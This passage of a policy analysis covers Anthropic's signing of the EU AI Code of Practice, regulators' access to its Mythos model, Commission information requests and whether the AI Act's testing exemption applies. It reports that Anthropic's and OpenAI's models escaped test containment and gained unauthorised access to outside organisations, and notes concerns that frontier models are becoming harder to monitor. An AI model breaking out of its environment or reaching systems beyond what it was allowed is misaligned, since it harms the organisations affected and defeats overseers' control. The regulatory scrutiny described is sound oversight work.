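| Google | 30 July | Sign | Hoped the Code would promote access to "secure, first-rate AI tools" | "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | By 31 July | Sign the Safety and Security chapter only | The Act and Code have "a portion that promotes AI safety" | Other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation"; copyright rules "clearly over-reach" |

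Mistral signed the Code early without being enthusiastic about the AI Act. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, it was among the European companies that had recently asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused.

OpenAI devoted much of its announcement to its plans for Europe, including data centres, AI in schools and national funds for start-ups. It also wanted compliance to be simpler for smaller companies. OpenAI has since described itself as the first US company to sign, so it evidently considers signing good publicity.

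Google acknowledged that the final Code was better than the first draft but still worried about trade secrets, which is understandable given how much the AI Office can see. The European office of CCIA, a technology trade association, was harsher, saying the Code "imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to Axios' *EU lays out the rules for complying with its AI regime* (2025).

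### Conviction or low cost?

Anthropic signed the Code because the Act bound it anyway and signing made compliance easier to prove. It is harder to explain why Anthropic was so much more positive about the Code than the other American companies were.

Anthropic may have signed for the reasons it gave. It had wanted its policy to inform regulation since before the Code existed, and it had asked for a legal duty to document risks. A company with those views would likely welcome the Code.

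The other possibility is that Anthropic could readily endorse the Code because it already did much of what the Code requires. It had capability thresholds, a testing programme and an officer in charge of them. Rules close to its own practice might also burden some competitors more than they burden Anthropic.

Ease of compliance can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI had a comparable policy but was noticeably less enthusiastic about European regulation. Meta published a new version of its safety framework on 14 July but refused to sign the Code four days later. xAI signed the most demanding chapter, although the Future of Life Institute found no oversight body or audit function in the framework xAI published that August. Complying also wasn't easy for Anthropic, which had to add tiers for two risks and open its full assessments to a foreign regulator.

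Conviction and self-interest are compatible explanations, since a company that believes in safety rules is likely to have adopted some of its own, which makes similar laws easier to follow. Conviction probably explains why Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy. Its choice of what to praise in the Code in July 2025 looks more like self-interest, because it emphasized weapons risks and flexibility and did not mention most of what would be new to it.

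Better evidence would come from where the Code requires more than the RSP did. Anthropic's comments on the drafts would show whether it supported compulsory tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation or tried to remove them. Its Framework would show whether it extended its security goal to the insiders it had excluded in May 2025. Delaying a profitable release to finish an assessment, or promptly reporting an embarrassing incident, would also be informative, since a company that supported the Code only because it was easy to comply with would have little reason to do either willingly.

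## What has happened between Anthropic and EU regulators since it signed?

Anthropic's dealings with EU regulators were mostly informal until August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand answers. Officials spent the spring discussing access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had withheld from general release. By October the company had received a formal request for information about its safety practices. The Commission may open a case in December 2026 or January 2027, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the events behind it.

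### What Anthropic has filed and published

Anthropic sends most of its filings under the Code only to the AI Office, so outsiders can't easily check whether the company has set risk tiers for cyber offence and manipulation, or whether its security goal now covers the insiders it excluded in May 2025.

The public gets more information under California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework under that law. Much of the same material could also be used for the Code, but the framework does not show that Anthropic has met the Code's requirements. The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its major models do not show this either, because they describe safety tests but are not the Model Reports that the Code requires.

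Outside assessments have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute assessed Anthropic and seven other developers against the Code in November 2025, using their published safety policies. For Anthropic, it used the RSP of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten.

In November 2026, three civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check what companies tell the regulator, since the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Their open letter mentions the need to verify computing power and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the appeal. The AI Office has few people for such work. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100.

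Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors carried on. That commitment had never been absolute, because the earlier policy had a clause about less careful competitors.

Even after Anthropic rewrote its RSP, the Code still bars it from going ahead with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic sets its own criteria for that judgement. If its Framework relied on the parts of the RSP that were removed, Anthropic would have needed new criteria, and would have had to tell the AI Office what it had changed and why. The AI Office would then know whether Anthropic had weakened its commitment under the Code, though the public might not find out.

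In August 2026, Anthropic signed another voluntary EU code, this one on marking AI-generated content. It supports the Act's transparency rules, which require providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them.

### Access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only members of Project Glasswing access to its Mythos model. The model was not available in the EU, so it was unclear what obligations the company had to European regulators.

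Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 17 April that Anthropic had committed to the Code, and that signatories had to assess and mitigate risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe". Landauro (2026) reported in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* that the Commission and Anthropic were already discussing the company's models, including the unreleased ones.

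Regnier was relying on the Code, which is a weaker basis than the Act because breaching the Code is not itself an offence. His reading still makes practical sense, because a model that can hack can harm Europeans from anywhere.

By 11 May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. According to ShareCompare (2026), Regnier described the contacts as good but less advanced than those with OpenAI, which had offered access to its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Commission could not yet compel either company. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

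Anthropic did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model before the enforcement powers began. ENISA advises on defence against attacks and does not enforce the AI Act, so this was different from giving the regulator access. The two bodies are not fully separate, however, because ENISA also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company restored them on 1 July. The Commission's planned blueprint for access to advanced models might help the EU decide who should use one first, but neither the blueprint nor the AI Act can override an American export ban. The Act lets the Commission keep a model off the European market, but it doesn't let the Commission require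 another government to allow a model's export.

European businesses had reason to plan for another interruption. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article for German software teams, Cornelißen (2026) advised project managers to record a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and to practice switching to a second supplier.

By 10 September, about five months after the Commission first confirmed the talks, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office's new powers may have helped secure access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic had made its offer to ENISA before the office had those powers.

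### Information requests and a possible case

The AI Office received its powers on 2 August and used them within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by 26 August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. The questions concerned safety, security, copyright and transparency.

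Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Anthropic's models accessed three organisations, and OpenAI's accessed the AI platform Hugging Face.

Cornelißen reported in September that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission had so far not said whether Anthropic or OpenAI had received one.

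*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in a speech on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She then named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in an interview with the German news agency dpa. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which carried the interview on 12 October, adds that several Chinese companies also received binding requests.

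Anthropic had therefore received a request by 12 October. Virkkunen's remarks do not make clear whether the request was part of the August round or came later. A later request would fit Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. That decision is the closest thing so far to an official judgement on Anthropic's disclosures, though it concerns the documents Anthropic supplied, not whether it broke the law.

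Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Anthropic had made commitments on all three subjects when it signed the Code.

She was speaking to the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped draft the Code's safety chapter. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting that day on loss of control, whether humans can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the experts warned that leading labs were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

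The Commission's public tone had already hardened. On 11 September, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, had told MLex four days earlier that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market. Regnier appears to be right about the law, because Article 93 allows such orders. It is harder to dismiss Scannell's practical doubt that a restriction would achieve much if people can still reach the model over the internet.

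In November the Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI more questions. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

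Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Both accounts could be accurate, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. The Commission had not announced any proceedings by 6 December.

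Opening a case would not mean that Anthropic had broken the law, and the case might not end in a fine. Before the Commission orders a company to change something, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Anthropic could therefore settle the matter by promising better containment, without a ruling on whether the Act applied to its tests.

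### Does the research exemption apply?

Anthropic's most obvious defence is that the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. Scannell told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent has been put into service because it escaped from a test.

The Act's wording gives him considerable support, because it exempts "any" such testing and makes no exception for a test that goes badly wrong. Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties, applies to providers of models on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that this could help OpenAI, which said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it had never released.

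The Commission accepts part of this argument. An official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for regulating such tests, but a weaker argument that the Act already regulates them. The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and a model can do harm without being placed there. The Commission could instead rely on the rule that the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", since an escaped model acts on real systems. But the phrase more naturally describes a trial that a company means to run in the real world, and Anthropic could say that it never intended one.

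Another argument is that the company had already used the model internally. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which appeared before the incidents, sets out how this argument could work. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the testing exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. A recital to the Act treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into an AI system that is itself on the market or in service. On Apollo's reading, the Act therefore applies once a developer gives its staff a system built on the model.

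A textual objection is that the Act covers both "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use, for AI systems, but mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Apollo finds the objection unpersuasive because frontier developers usually build a model into a system, with tools and permissions, before using it internally. It acknowledges that the question remains open.

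Even if Apollo is right, its argument may not apply to Anthropic's tests, because experiments before internal deployment would still be exempt. The Commission would have to show that Anthropic was already using the model for other work, or that the test itself amounted to deployment. The Act's separate exemption for purely scientific models would probably help Anthropic less, because it develops Claude to sell.

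Bloomberg's sources described another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be the Commission's better case, because it wouldn't have to prove that an escape counts as a release. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and loss of control is one of the risks the Code requires signatories to assess. If Anthropic later released the model in the EU, the AI Office could ask whether the company had dealt honestly with the containment failure in its risk assessment for that release. If the model never reached the market, Anthropic could reply that the Act didn't require it to assess the model.

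The outcome therefore depends on facts the Commission has been asking about and on others it will need to find in Anthropic's records. The most important is the model's release history. Euronews described it as a "recent" Anthropic model and reported that both companies' incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. But if Anthropic had already released the model in Europe, the exemption would not cover further tests of it.

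The two cases could also differ in their links to the EU. The OpenAI incident affected customers there, which fits the official's theory about effects on the market. For the same theory to apply to Anthropic, at least one of the three organisations would need a link to the EU. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. The argument about risk assessment would depend more on Anthropic's internal records, especially on what it knew beforehand about the weaknesses of its test environment and what it changed afterwards.

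Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents one by one was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain soon how it interprets the exemption. If a broad reading is correct, he said, the EU would need to update the law, because the danger begins when a capability exists, not when a company launches a product. Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, argued that the existing Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

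California's SB 53 is more explicit, requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Anthropic endorsed that law, so it would be awkward for the company to argue in Brussels that such risks should be left to developers. It could still argue that the EU has not yet passed a law that covers them.
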